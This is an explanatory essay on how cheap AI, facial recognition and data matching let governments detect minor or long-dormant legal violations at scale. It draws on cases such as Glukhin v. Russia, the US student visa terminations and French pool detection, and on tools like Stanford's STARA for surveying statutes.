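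A government might not need most of those cameras. Processing the footage from 120,000 cameras, about as many as Flock has, would cost $38 million a year at $315 per camera. A large police department could afford its share of that today.

A model that reads one frame every ten seconds could easily spot offences that last for minutes or hours, such as a car parked in the wrong place, a shop open on a Sunday or a person standing with a banner, but it would often miss brief ones. A car travelling at 30 mph crosses a 40-metre view in three seconds, so the model would have only a 30% chance of getting a single frame of it, and could not work out its speed from one frame. A pickpocket needs even less time. Cheap sampling would therefore favour enforcing petty rules about where people are and what they have with them. Reading one frame a second would catch more, but would raise the national bill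 to $315 billion unless software first discarded the frames in which nothing had changed.

Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, so that reading every camera would cost about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He gives no evidence for that rate. Prices have fallen very quickly, but partly because small new models can match much larger old ones, and a model that already costs only 10 cents per million tokens may have less room to shrink. After four years, the $31.5 billion would fall to about $3 million if prices dropped tenfold a year, $390 million if they dropped threefold and $2 billion if they halved. His forecast for the whole country therefore depends on the rate, but a government that wanted to read the cameras in one city's centre could already pay the current price.

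### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights described how Moscow police used cameras to enforce a very minor rule against a protester.

In August 2019 the Russian authorities charged an activist, Konstantin Kotov, with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The case caused an outcry. On 23 August Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground alone, without obstructing anybody, carrying a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests.

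A police anti-extremism unit found pictures of a man on a public Telegram channel during routine monitoring of the internet. The pictures did not include his name, but by 26 August, less than two days after reporting the find, the unit had identified him and knew his address. On 30 August officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later police arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him that the station's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

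A person in Russia can generally demonstrate alone without telling the authorities, but must give notice if the demonstration uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283), the maximum for the offence. An appeal court upheld the conviction and said it was irrelevant that he had been peaceful.

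Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European judges inferred it from the speed of the identification, which the police had not otherwise explained, and from the government's failure to deny the claim. The government had also defended the arrest by citing a decree that required underground stations to have cameras capable of identifying wanted people.

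The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. They doubted that anyone could have foreseen that a piece of cardboard would count as an object requiring notice. They also found that Russian law let police process biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, in connection with any court proceedings, however trivial the offence. They considered facial recognition highly intrusive and held that a peaceful man's failure to give notice could not justify it. The judges did not rule out all police use of the technology, and Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as allowing it if detailed rules and safeguards are in place.

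The court awarded Glukhin €9,800, plus €6,400 in costs. He may never receive the money, because Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights that September.

Finding Glukhin took manual work as well as facial recognition. Officers watched recordings from several stations and requested footage of one 20-minute period from 22 cameras at a single station, which comes to more than seven hours of video. No police force trying to make good use of its time would do this for a €283 fine. The cameras made it possible to find him, but the police also had to consider his display of a cardboard figure important enough to justify the work.

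OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project quoted in the judgment, found evidence that this was part of a pattern. It counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained protesters after an event had ended, and reported that the practice became widespread in 2020. By September of that year, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 public cameras had live facial recognition. OVD-Info noted that police did not use the technology on a large scale against jaywalkers or fare dodgers, though the cameras must have recorded many of them. It concluded that the main aim was to persecute the government's opponents. That inference is persuasive, because police who only wanted to enforce minor rules would have had much easier targets.

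### Why most matches can be wrong

The man police arrested was the one in the photographs. But when a system searches a large crowd for a rare violation, most of the people it flags will be innocent, even if it is right 99% of the time.

Suppose that a million people pass a city's cameras and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are breaking a certain rule. A detector that flags 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 of the 100 violators, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. When the violation is common, a much larger share of the detector's flags are correct. The second column below uses the rate for 30 mph roads in Britain, where 43% of cars exceeded the limit.

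| | Rare violation | Common violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violators among 1,000,000 people | 100 | 430,000 |
| Violators flagged | 99 | 425,700 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | 5,700 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 99% | 1.3% |

In general, the probability that a flagged person is a violator is

P = sr / (sr + e(1 − r))

where r is the share of people who are breaking the rule, s is the share of violators the detector flags and e is the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. When violations are rare, P reaches one half only if e is about as small as r. In the example, the detector would have to be wrong about just one innocent person in 10,000. Looking for one wanted man among the millions of passengers on the Moscow underground is harder still.

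A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Retesting all 10,098 flagged people with 99% accuracy would then leave 98 violators and 100 innocent people. But a second camera may misread the same dirty plate, and a second face-matching program may confuse the same two brothers. A human reviewer can catch some of these errors, but spending five minutes on each flagged person would take about 840 hours, so the police would again be doing a large part of the work themselves. An agency might skip the review to save money, particularly if it only wanted a reason to stop people.

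Wrong matches have led armed officers to innocent people. The ACLU describes a case in which police held a mother and her children at gunpoint after plate readers wrongly flagged their car as stolen. In another case involving Flock, a federal judge approved a $35,000 settlement between a man named Upchurch and the officer who arrested him, according to The Flaw. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse and error, including wrongful stops and detentions. The list doesn't give an error rate, but at 20 billion scans a month, even one false alert per million scans would send police 20,000 false alerts a month.

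Flock has also begun offering police an AI tool that reports drivers whose movements look suspicious, according to *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025). Few drivers are on their way to or from committing a crime, while many take odd routes for ordinary reasons, so false matches are likely to outnumber true ones. These reports are also harder to check than stolen-car alerts, because an officer can compare a stolen car's plate with the photograph before stopping anyone but may have no way to test a report of a suspicious route except by stopping the car.

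## How searching existing records turns up old violations

Officials have to install a camera before a violation to catch it, but they can find past violations by searching the huge numbers of records that governments already hold. The usual method is **data matching**, which compares two or more sets of records to find people who appear to have broken a rule.

Suppose a city requires a licence for every dog and suspects that many owners have never bought one. It could look for them in five steps:

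1. Obtain two sets of records, such as the city's list of dog licences and local vets' lists of rabies vaccinations. (Governments can also buy records from data brokers.)
2. Link the two lists by the owner's name and address.
3. Apply a rule that flags every vaccinated dog without a licence.
4. Review the flagged cases.
5. Send each remaining owner a fine.

The linking step goes wrong when two people share a name, or when one list has "Liz" and the other "Elizabeth". Some entries will be out of date because a dog has died or its owner has moved away. The search may also flag guide dogs if the city exempts them. A careful review can catch all of these errors, but it takes more work than any other step. The search will also miss owners who never take their dogs to a vet, so everyone it finds will have obeyed at least one of the rules.

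### The student visa checks

In March 2025 the US government began comparing a national crime database with its records in SEVIS, the system that schools and immigration officials use to keep track of foreign students. Andre Watson, the Homeland Security official whose division ran the search, explained it under questioning on 29 April (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

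Watson's staff ran just under 1.3 million names through the crime database in batches. He estimated that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, did this in two to three weeks. If the employees worked 40 hours a week, they spent between 800 and 2,400 hours on it. Looking up the names by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken about 108,000 hours. Watson had been in his post for more than four years and knew of no earlier search of students on this scale.

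The search produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether the person in the crime database was the student, which left just over 6,400 names. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, attributes the drop to false matches. If so, about 60% of the original hits were wrong, even though fewer than one student in a hundred had a false match. A later check found another 23.

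Most of the harm came from correct matches. The crime database includes people arrested but never convicted, people with traffic citations and even missing persons. Watson agreed that a hit could mean any of these, but said his staff had reviewed the cases one by one and sorted them by charge and outcome. AIP says it is unclear whether this review spared anyone.

Officials appear to have moved quickly, according to emails in the case. On 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet of 735 students. The department replied within 24 hours, separating students with valid visas from those without, and asked Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS records of those without. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered the termination of the records of every student on the list.

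Akshar Patel, one of the 735, was about to graduate in information systems. Police in Texas had once cited him for reckless driving because he was speeding, but the case was dismissed. The government's file recorded the dismissal, and Patel said he had told federal agencies about the citation at least twice. His SEVIS record listed the reason for termination as "failure to maintain status, criminal hit and/or visa revocation".

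The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas. Many other students on the list had visas that had already expired, which is not a violation, because a visa only allows someone to enter the country. The government's lawyer told Judge Ana Reyes that Patel had been in the United States lawfully all along. He described the termination as a red flag for schools and other agencies to investigate, and conceded that the reason on Patel's record was the wrong one. But some schools had told students to stop attending classes, and Patel was still attending his only because Reyes had issued an emergency order.

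By the time of the hearing, students had filed about 60 lawsuits around the country. The government began restoring records in late April. "They got tired of losing," said Charles Kuck, a lawyer for some of the students, in WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*. A new policy, dated 26 April, barred officials from terminating a record over a revoked visa until they had confirmed the revocation, but left them broad discretion to terminate records for other reasons. Reyes said everyone could agree the government's action had been "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for overturning an agency's decision. She pressed the two sides to settle Patel's case without a ruling on the wider policy.

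Data matching had made detection easy, and officials could then revoke a visa or terminate a SEVIS record without first going to a judge or hearing from the student. A lawyer who represented about 125 of the students told Reyes that none of them had received any notice. The courts became involved only when students sued. When Reyes said that deporting everyone caught speeding would leave very few people in the country, Watson replied that he did not know "that we have the capacity at this present time to do that".

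### Finding swimming pools from the air

French homeowners pay more property tax if they have a permanent swimming pool, and many had not declared theirs. *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), a report by two members of the National Assembly, describes how the tax authority found the undeclared pools.

France's national mapping agency photographs the whole country from aeroplanes every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. Software picks out the outlines of pools and compares them with what owners have declared. An official checks every discrepancy by hand. If a pool seems undeclared, the tax authority asks the owner to correct the declaration before it sends a bill.

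A trial that began in nine departments in 2021 found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million, or about €500 a pool. The authority then extended the search to the rest of mainland France and had contacted more than 120,000 owners by June 2023. It expected about €40 million in extra revenue for 2024. The total cost of the project, which now also covers other undeclared buildings, is about €35 million.

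More than 60% of the software's detections are false. It mistakes farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and sometimes assigns a real pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it. The tax authority accepted this error rate because a stricter setting would have missed more untaxed pools. If the same rate applied nationally, officials had to reject at least 180,000 false detections to find 120,000 owners.

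Officials can't settle every case from a photograph. A pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and can't be moved without demolishing it, so they often have to discuss the details with the owner. Pirès Beaune and Amiel add that some owners had acted in good faith, including people whose pool builder had assured them they would owe no tax.

The first matches in France and the United States were wrong about equally often, but the French system was much fairer. French officials checked whether they had found the right owner and whether that owner had broken the rule, then gave the owner a chance to answer. Without those checks, the tax authority would have billed more people who owed nothing than people who owed tax. Australia's Robodebt scheme also billed people who owed nothing. The French search was also simpler, since a pool stays where it is and an inspector can go and look at it.

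### Millions of reports from banks

American banks must report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of $5,000 or more if, for example, it suspects that the money came from crime, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if they don't look suspicious.

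FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites another FinCEN count of 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year.

Government investigators read far more suspicious activity reports (SARs) than the finance writer Patrick McKenzie has claimed. He said in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that nobody reads 99.99% of them, which would mean the whole government reads about 480 a year, but he gave no source for the figure. Investigators reviewed 16,172 bank reports of various kinds for just 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for a FinCEN award. Teams of investigators also look through SARs for new cases. The ABA Banking Journal (2019) counted 149 such teams, covering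 every federal judicial district, and slides by an IRS manager, Clark (2010), describe each team as proactively reviewing the reports from its area.

Most reports probably still get little attention. Nobody knows the exact share, because agencies largely don't track how they use the reports. The best available figure is for cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of those filed between 2014 and 2023. This figure excludes reports that some federal agencies read in their own copies of the data.

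Officials search bank reports far more often than they read them. Nearly all of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025 came from federal agencies that have the data built into their own systems. Officials usually already have a suspect when they search. Of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened that year, 88.6% had at least one bank report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7% started from a bank report.

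A language model could make it practical to start from the reports. If each SAR were 2,000 tokens long, a year's worth would total 9.6 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for reading security cameras, a model could read them all for $960. Even a model 100 times as expensive would cost less than $100,000. People spending ten minutes on each report would need 800,000 hours, which would cost $40 million at $50 an hour.

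An agency could use the model to rank every SAR by how likely it was to reveal a crime, or to summarise everything the reports contain about one person. McKenzie warns that such a summary could reveal where someone goes to church if the reports included large cash donations. An official can already look up a person by name, so the summary would mainly save reading time. Ranking all the reports would be a bigger change, because the official wouldn't need a suspect to start with.

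A SAR records only a bank's suspicion. Investigators would still have to obtain the underlying records and prove an offence, so they could follow up only a small fraction of the new leads. They might well choose the easiest, such as people who split up cash deposits to keep each one under the $10,000 reporting limit, which is a federal crime even if the money is legal. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, an audit of how IRS investigators used that law, recommended controls on how the teams that review SARs select their cases. Inflation has also widened the reporting rule without a vote in Congress. The Treasury set the limit in 1972, and GAO calculated that an equivalent limit in 2023 would have been about $72,880.

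### When the policy changes after the record

FinCEN already searches old reports to answer new questions. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* describes a search of reports from 2023 to 2025 for signs of smuggling. The search covered 67,540 reports, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*.

Officials could search old records for violations of a dormant law. People have little reason to hide conduct that nobody punishes, so they may leave plenty of evidence in messages, bookings and payments. If a new government then decides to enforce the law, it can use that evidence instead of waiting for new violations. The expected penalty was close to zero when people committed the earlier violations, and raising it afterwards cannot deter those violations.

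Limitation periods restrict how far back prosecutors can go by setting a deadline for bringing charges. The deadline is five years for most federal crimes and two years for misdemeanors in New York. If New York had started enforcing its adultery ban again in January 2020, prosecutors could have charged only adultery committed since January 2018. The number of old violations open to prosecution is generally the number recorded each year multiplied by the limitation period in years. If 100,000 violations of a law are recorded each year, prosecutors could charge 200,000 under a two-year limit and 500,000 under a five-year limit.

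Some crimes have longer time limits or none. England has no general time limit for serious offences, though most minor ones have the same six-month limit as speeding. The time limit can also start later if the law treats a failure to comply as an offence that continues until the person complies. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to register for the draft was not a continuing offence, so the five-year limit ran from the original registration deadline. Congress changed the law in response, and prosecutors can now generally bring charges until a man who failed to register turns 31.

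Limitation periods exist partly because evidence deteriorates. Stored records reduce this problem more for prosecutors than for defendants. A database may still hold the record of a four-year-old cash deposit after the customer has lost the receipt that would explain it.

The ban on retroactive criminal law does little to protect people who broke a dormant law, because the law was already in force when they broke it and only the enforcement policy has changed. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to punish conduct that was legal at the time or to increase the punishment afterwards, and the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar rule. The ban does prevent a legislature from reviving a prosecution after the limitation period has expired, as the US Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003). Courts have generally let legislatures extend a period that is still running.

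People who broke a law while a court ruling protected their conduct have a stronger defence. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered defendants who had transported an allegedly obscene film before the Court narrowed the protection for such material. It held that prosecutors could not use the new standard to punish conduct that the earlier one had protected. The same reasoning should protect a doctor who performed an abortion while there was a constitutional right to one, even if a state's old ban later became enforceable.

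These protections apply mainly to criminal punishment. The French tax authority could charge owners up to four times the annual tax to make up for the years in which they had not declared a pool. Deportation also counts as a civil matter in American law. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to deport immigrants for having belonged to the Communist Party, although their membership had ended before Congress made it a ground for deportation in 1940. The same Act created the duty to register. American law also sets no general deadline for starting deportation proceedings.

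Old conduct can also lead to a new offence. A non-citizen who knowingly lies about an uncharged crime on the 2025 registration form can be prosecuted for the lie, even if the limitation period for the crime expired years ago.

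## How language models find forgotten laws and fit them to facts

Old records are useful to a prosecutor only if somebody knows which law the conduct they describe broke. The French tax authority knew the rule on swimming pools before it looked at any photographs. But governments also have many laws that no current official has in mind, and listing those laws has proved surprisingly hard.

In 1982, the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes, hoping to persuade Congress to rewrite the criminal code. Its lawyers reviewed every page of the US Code by hand, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes*. After two years, they could only estimate that there were about 3,000. Ronald Gainer, who ran the project, later said that a person might not learn the true number even in several lifetimes.

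Federal crimes are hard to count because the US Code now runs to about 33 million words and many crimes are outside the part devoted to criminal law. The total also depends on what is treated as one crime, since a statute that bans making, selling or importing something could count as one offence or three. In 2019 researchers at two American think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, searched the code by computer for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". They found 1,510 sections that create at least one crime and estimated that these contain 5,199 crimes. The search would have missed any crime that Congress worded unusually.

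Federal agencies also create crimes through regulations, which fill over 175,000 pages. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to publish lists of these offences, and the Department of Justice (2026) issued its report the following April. Before starting a case under a regulation, the attorney general must now consider whether the offence is on a list. But the order exempts immigration rules, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14294* notes.

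### How STARA searches a legal code

Researchers at Stanford built a program called the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, for problems like Gainer's. It produces a **statutory survey**, a complete list of the provisions in a legal code that bear on one question. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues described the program in *What Is the Law?* (2025).

Much of the difficulty is that a piece of a statute often means little by itself. Suppose a clause reads "(3) sells any such bird". The words that make this a crime ("Whoever knowingly") may come at the top of the section, the prison term at the bottom, and the definition of "bird" in another chapter. A language model given only the clause could not determine whether it created a crime, a civil penalty or neither.

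STARA first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one belongs in the hierarchy. It then combines short units and divides long ones to make pieces of roughly 1,000 words. To each piece it adds the headings above it, the definitions of any special terms, the opening words of any sentence that began in a parent clause, and any later words that change the meaning.

The user then describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed instructions. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidates. The model processes each candidate with its attached context, classifies it as a match or not, with an explanation, and extracts details such as the penalty. Users can skip the filter and run the model on the whole code, but this costs more.

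STARA found 1,983 provisions that create federal crimes, 514 of which were missing from the 2019 list. To measure recall, the share of relevant provisions that a search finds, the researchers removed wrong or outdated entries from the 2019 list and checked how many of the remaining 1,469 STARA had found. It had found 99.8% of them, missing about three.

The researchers could not use the 2019 list to measure precision, the share of results that are relevant, because every new discovery would have counted as a mistake. Instead, they read 50 randomly chosen results and judged 49 (98%) to be correct.

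The precision figure is uncertain because it rests on a sample of 50. One entry in the sample was wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would mean about 210 wrong entries. The recall figure may be too high because, as the Stanford team acknowledges, STARA and the 2019 researchers both used keywords and could have missed the same oddly worded crimes. Even so, STARA added about a third to the best existing list, and a lawyer can check each addition by reading it.

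The team also ran the same language model without the context or the improved instructions. It still found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of its results were right, probably because it confused crimes with civil penalties and workplace discipline. Context helped even more when the model had to state what each law prohibited, how serious the offence was and what the penalty was. It got all three right 28% of the time without the extra help and 76% with it. That is good enough for a first list, but a prosecutor who relied on the summaries would get some part of the law wrong about a quarter of the time.

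General research tools did far worse at the time. Google's Deep Research found 14% of the known crimes and OpenAI's found 4%. A survey tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7% and cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

STARA is also fast and cheap. San Francisco's city attorney wanted a list of every commission the city had created, which meant searching the municipal code and 15,833 resolutions. STARA took 20 minutes, and the computing cost 86 cents. It found all 111 commissions already known from those texts, as well as 33 more commissions. The researchers estimated that a person would have needed at least eight hours, and two city employees who tried part of the job missed some of the known commissions.

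### Old ordinances in 9,623 places

Local law is harder to search than federal law because no single collection exists. Commercial publishers host most local codes on websites designed for reading one page at a time. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) gathered the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, and converted them to plain text. The conversion cost around 30 cents per 1,000 pages, or about $2,100 in total.

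They also trained a model to score laws in the collection by how much judgement they leave to officials. Someone looking for broad laws to use against a particular person could sort by that score. But the score is based on another model's interpretation of the text and may not match how officials apply the law.

Stanford RegLab's *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) is a search for discriminatory laws in 9,623 cities, counties and towns, which together cover about 75% of the US population. It had six steps:

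1. The researchers collected the local codes, which contain about nine million sections.
2. A language model picked out laws that refer to any of eight protected categories, such as race, sex or disability.
3. The model flagged those that treat a group differently.
4. Software grouped the flagged laws by the kind of treatment, and the researchers removed groups that were unlikely to be discriminatory, such as rules that help disabled people.
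5. A model classified each remaining law by five attributes, including whether it openly names a group and whether it uses demeaning language.
6. A model rated how likely each law was to be illegal, and people reviewed the results, using the ratings to decide what to read first.

The search produced nearly 10,000 laws for human review. Crawfordville, Georgia, still has an ordinance against appearing in public in clothes "not appropriate to such person's sex". El Paso, Texas, forbids knowingly providing a room for sex to a man and woman who are not married to each other. In Sturgis, Michigan, certain licensed businesses must not let "known prostitutes, homosexuals, vagrants" frequent their premises. The *Appendix for Hidden in Plain Text* puts the cost of the whole process at about $10,000, or roughly a tenth of a cent per section of law.

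Human review was essential because only 46.6% of the laws the model rated clearly illegal had the same rating from the researchers, in a comparison of 306 laws. The model did find 88% of the laws the researchers considered clearly illegal. Another model, GPT-5.1, was right more often when it rated a law clearly illegal (63.7%), but it found only 55.2% of the clearly illegal laws.

A search of legal text also cannot show whether a law is dormant, because a code does not record how often officials use it. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) warns that the flagged laws may be unenforced, or that later or higher law may have displaced them. To find dormant laws, an official would have to compare the list of offences with records of past charges and pick out the offences never charged. This is ordinary data matching, which needs a language model only to prepare the list of offences.

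### What tests across 50 states found

STARA's federal results came from a single code with consistent formatting. Unemployment insurance is a harder test because each state regulates it in its own words. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling a comparison of these laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the comparison into test questions. They found that the best of five general models, given a search tool, answered about 68% correctly.

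*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from this test. A typical question was whether a given state lets people keep unemployment benefits while starting a business.

| System | Answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
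| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers where the department's comparison indicated "no". The researchers checked each one against the statutes and found that 135 were correct. Expert lawyers whose job was to know these laws had overlooked them, which suggests that governments have lost track of many laws besides obscure crimes.

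Some of STARA's developers took part in this study, and the researchers made the full corrections only for STARA. The commercial products' scores should therefore be slightly higher than the table shows. But when the researchers checked "yes" answers that seemed wrong on three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 were right, so full corrections would probably not have closed the gap with STARA.

Expired rules caused many of STARA's remaining errors. One Michigan provision sets a formula for benefits, but only for claims in benefit years that began before October 2000. The text is still in the code, and STARA reported it as the state's method, though the question had not specified whether expired rules counted. Such mistakes matter a great deal in a search for old laws, because a law that has expired by its own terms cannot support a prosecution but can look much like a dormant law that still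 can.

STARA also missed 69 provisions that the department's lawyers had listed. Often the keyword filter had removed them because a state used unusual wording. In other cases the rule existed only in a regulation or an official interpretation, which STARA had not searched.

STARA ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer reasoning errors, but they still have trouble with some statutes. *Legal Opacity and Protest Enforcement in U.S. Cities* compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with human readers on 11 features of protest law in California and Texas. The models did well on clearly defined features but needed human checks where a statute was ambiguous and spread over several provisions. Such statutes also give officials the most room to choose an interpretation.

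### Tools that draft reports and suggest charges

To identify who has broken the laws on a list, somebody still has to describe what a person did and match the description to an offence. Police and prosecutors have begun to use software for both tasks.

Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon released in 2024, drafts a police report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide on a charge, though Draft One does not make that decision itself. In a randomised trial led by the criminologist Ian Adams with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers who used Draft One finished their reports no faster than officers who did not.

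When police in Heber City, Utah, tested report-writing software, it produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. That mistake is easy to catch, but an officer in a hurry might not notice that the software had attributed a bystander's words to the suspect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One, a report-writing program, did not keep its original draft, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words the officer had written. California now requires police to keep the first draft.

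Software that suggests charges is older than today's language models. In 2021 Chinese researchers reported that their program, tested with prosecutors in Shanghai's Pudong district, could choose among eight common charges from a description of the case with more than 97% accuracy. One of the eight was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that Chinese police have often used against critics. The researchers had trained the program on more than 17,000 past cases. A program trained this way learns which charges prosecutors usually bring, including any habit of bringing vague charges against particular people.

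A system that learns from past cases would be of little use for reviving a dormant law, because it would have none to learn from. Research data have the same gap. One large Chinese collection that Hariri and Ho describe contains 2.6 million criminal cases but covers only 183 articles of the criminal code. A language model can work from the text of a statute instead, so it can propose a charge that no prosecutor has brought in living memory.

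Language models rarely invent whole statutes when asked which law applies to a situation. *Place Matters* (2025) tested several models on scenarios set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and only 0.5% of the responses named a law that did not exist. The other errors were citing a non-existent part of a real law and misstating what a law provides. Misstating a law is probably the most dangerous error, because a quick check will confirm that the law exists.

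Lawyers sometimes skip even the quick check. Afane and colleagues count more than 400 court cases worldwide that involved citations or statutes that AI had fabricated. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare a filing that contained an inaccurate citation.

### Checking one person against every federal crime

STARA starts with a question about the law, but a prosecutor could also start with a person and ask a model to compare that person's conduct with each of the 1,983 provisions in turn. If the description of the conduct and each provision were 1,000 words long, the model would read about 5.3 million tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for security cameras, this would cost 53 cents per person, or $530 for 1,000 people.

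The results would include many mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly matched 1% of the provisions to each innocent person. That would be about 20 false matches per person, or 20,000 for the whole group. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each would need 10,000 hours to review them all, which would make the method very inefficient for ordinary law enforcement. But a prosecutor who wanted to charge one particular person would have only a short list to review, and could stop at the first charge that held up.

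### Would a model apply the law more strictly than a judge?

Two experiments at the University of Chicago suggest that language models follow legal rules more closely than judges do. The first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

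Strictly speaking, only the precedent should have mattered. It strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the reverse pattern. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions, so the experiment is better evidence of the general pattern than of the size of the difference.

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a driver had injured a passenger in a road accident and the court had to decide which state's law applied. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that the researchers varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 always reached the result that Posner and Saran considered legally correct, while the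 judges did so 52% of the time.

Reasonable judges can disagree when a flexible standard requires them to weigh several considerations, so that figure does not mean they decide at random. Even a numerical speed limit leaves choices to the programmer who turns it into code. Posner and Saran argued after the first experiment that the judges' apparent weakness was a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, drew attention to this argument and to their finding that GPT-4o had decided much as law students did.

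This difference could matter for dormant laws. The magistrates who refused to convict Londoners on an informer's word used the kind of judgement that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not show. A model screening cases for a prosecutor's office might approve a charge under a century-old statute even if an experienced lawyer would find the charge ridiculous. The office could instruct the model to reject such charges, but only if someone wanted them rejected. Neither experiment tested the screening of charges directly, since one involved an appeal and the other a civil claim.

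Judges are already using these tools for smaller questions. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

### Finding a law and proving a violation

Posner and Saran supplied the facts in their experiments, but in a real prosecution, the state still has to prove them after it finds a suitable law.

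El Paso's ordinance on unmarried couples shows how much a prosecutor may still have to prove. Even if the ordinance survived a constitutional challenge, which it might not, the prosecutor would have to prove that a hotel clerk provided a room, that the guests were a man and a woman who were not married to each other, that the room was for sex, and that the clerk knew this. The hotel's booking system would prove the first point. Marriage records might help with the second, although the couple could have married in another country. Hardly any record would show what the clerk knew.

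A language model can list these requirements in seconds and search thousands of documents for evidence of each, but it cannot supply evidence that does not exist. The registration prosecutions in Louisiana failed for lack of evidence. Laws that require no proof of knowledge are much easier to apply from records alone, so a search for usable old laws would tend to favour them.

### The same list for repeal and prosecution

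Most people who have built these tools want governments to remove old laws. By July 2026 the Stanford team had searched 500 million words of state statutes for outdated reporting duties, commissions and fees, and New York was using the results in a review of its rules, according to SIEPR's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*. San Francisco had already used STARA to cut its own reporting duties. In New York the search found a Red Scare provision that requires the state's education board to report on action against "subversive" teachers. The US Supreme Court ruled the measure unconstitutional in 1967, but the reporting duty is still in the code.

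A prosecutor could use the same software by changing the description of what to look for. RegLab has put its flagged ordinances on a public website so that cities can reconsider them, and an official who wanted to enforce one could find it there too. The federal government ordered lists of regulatory crimes to protect people from excessive prosecution, but prosecutors can also use those lists to find offenses to charge.

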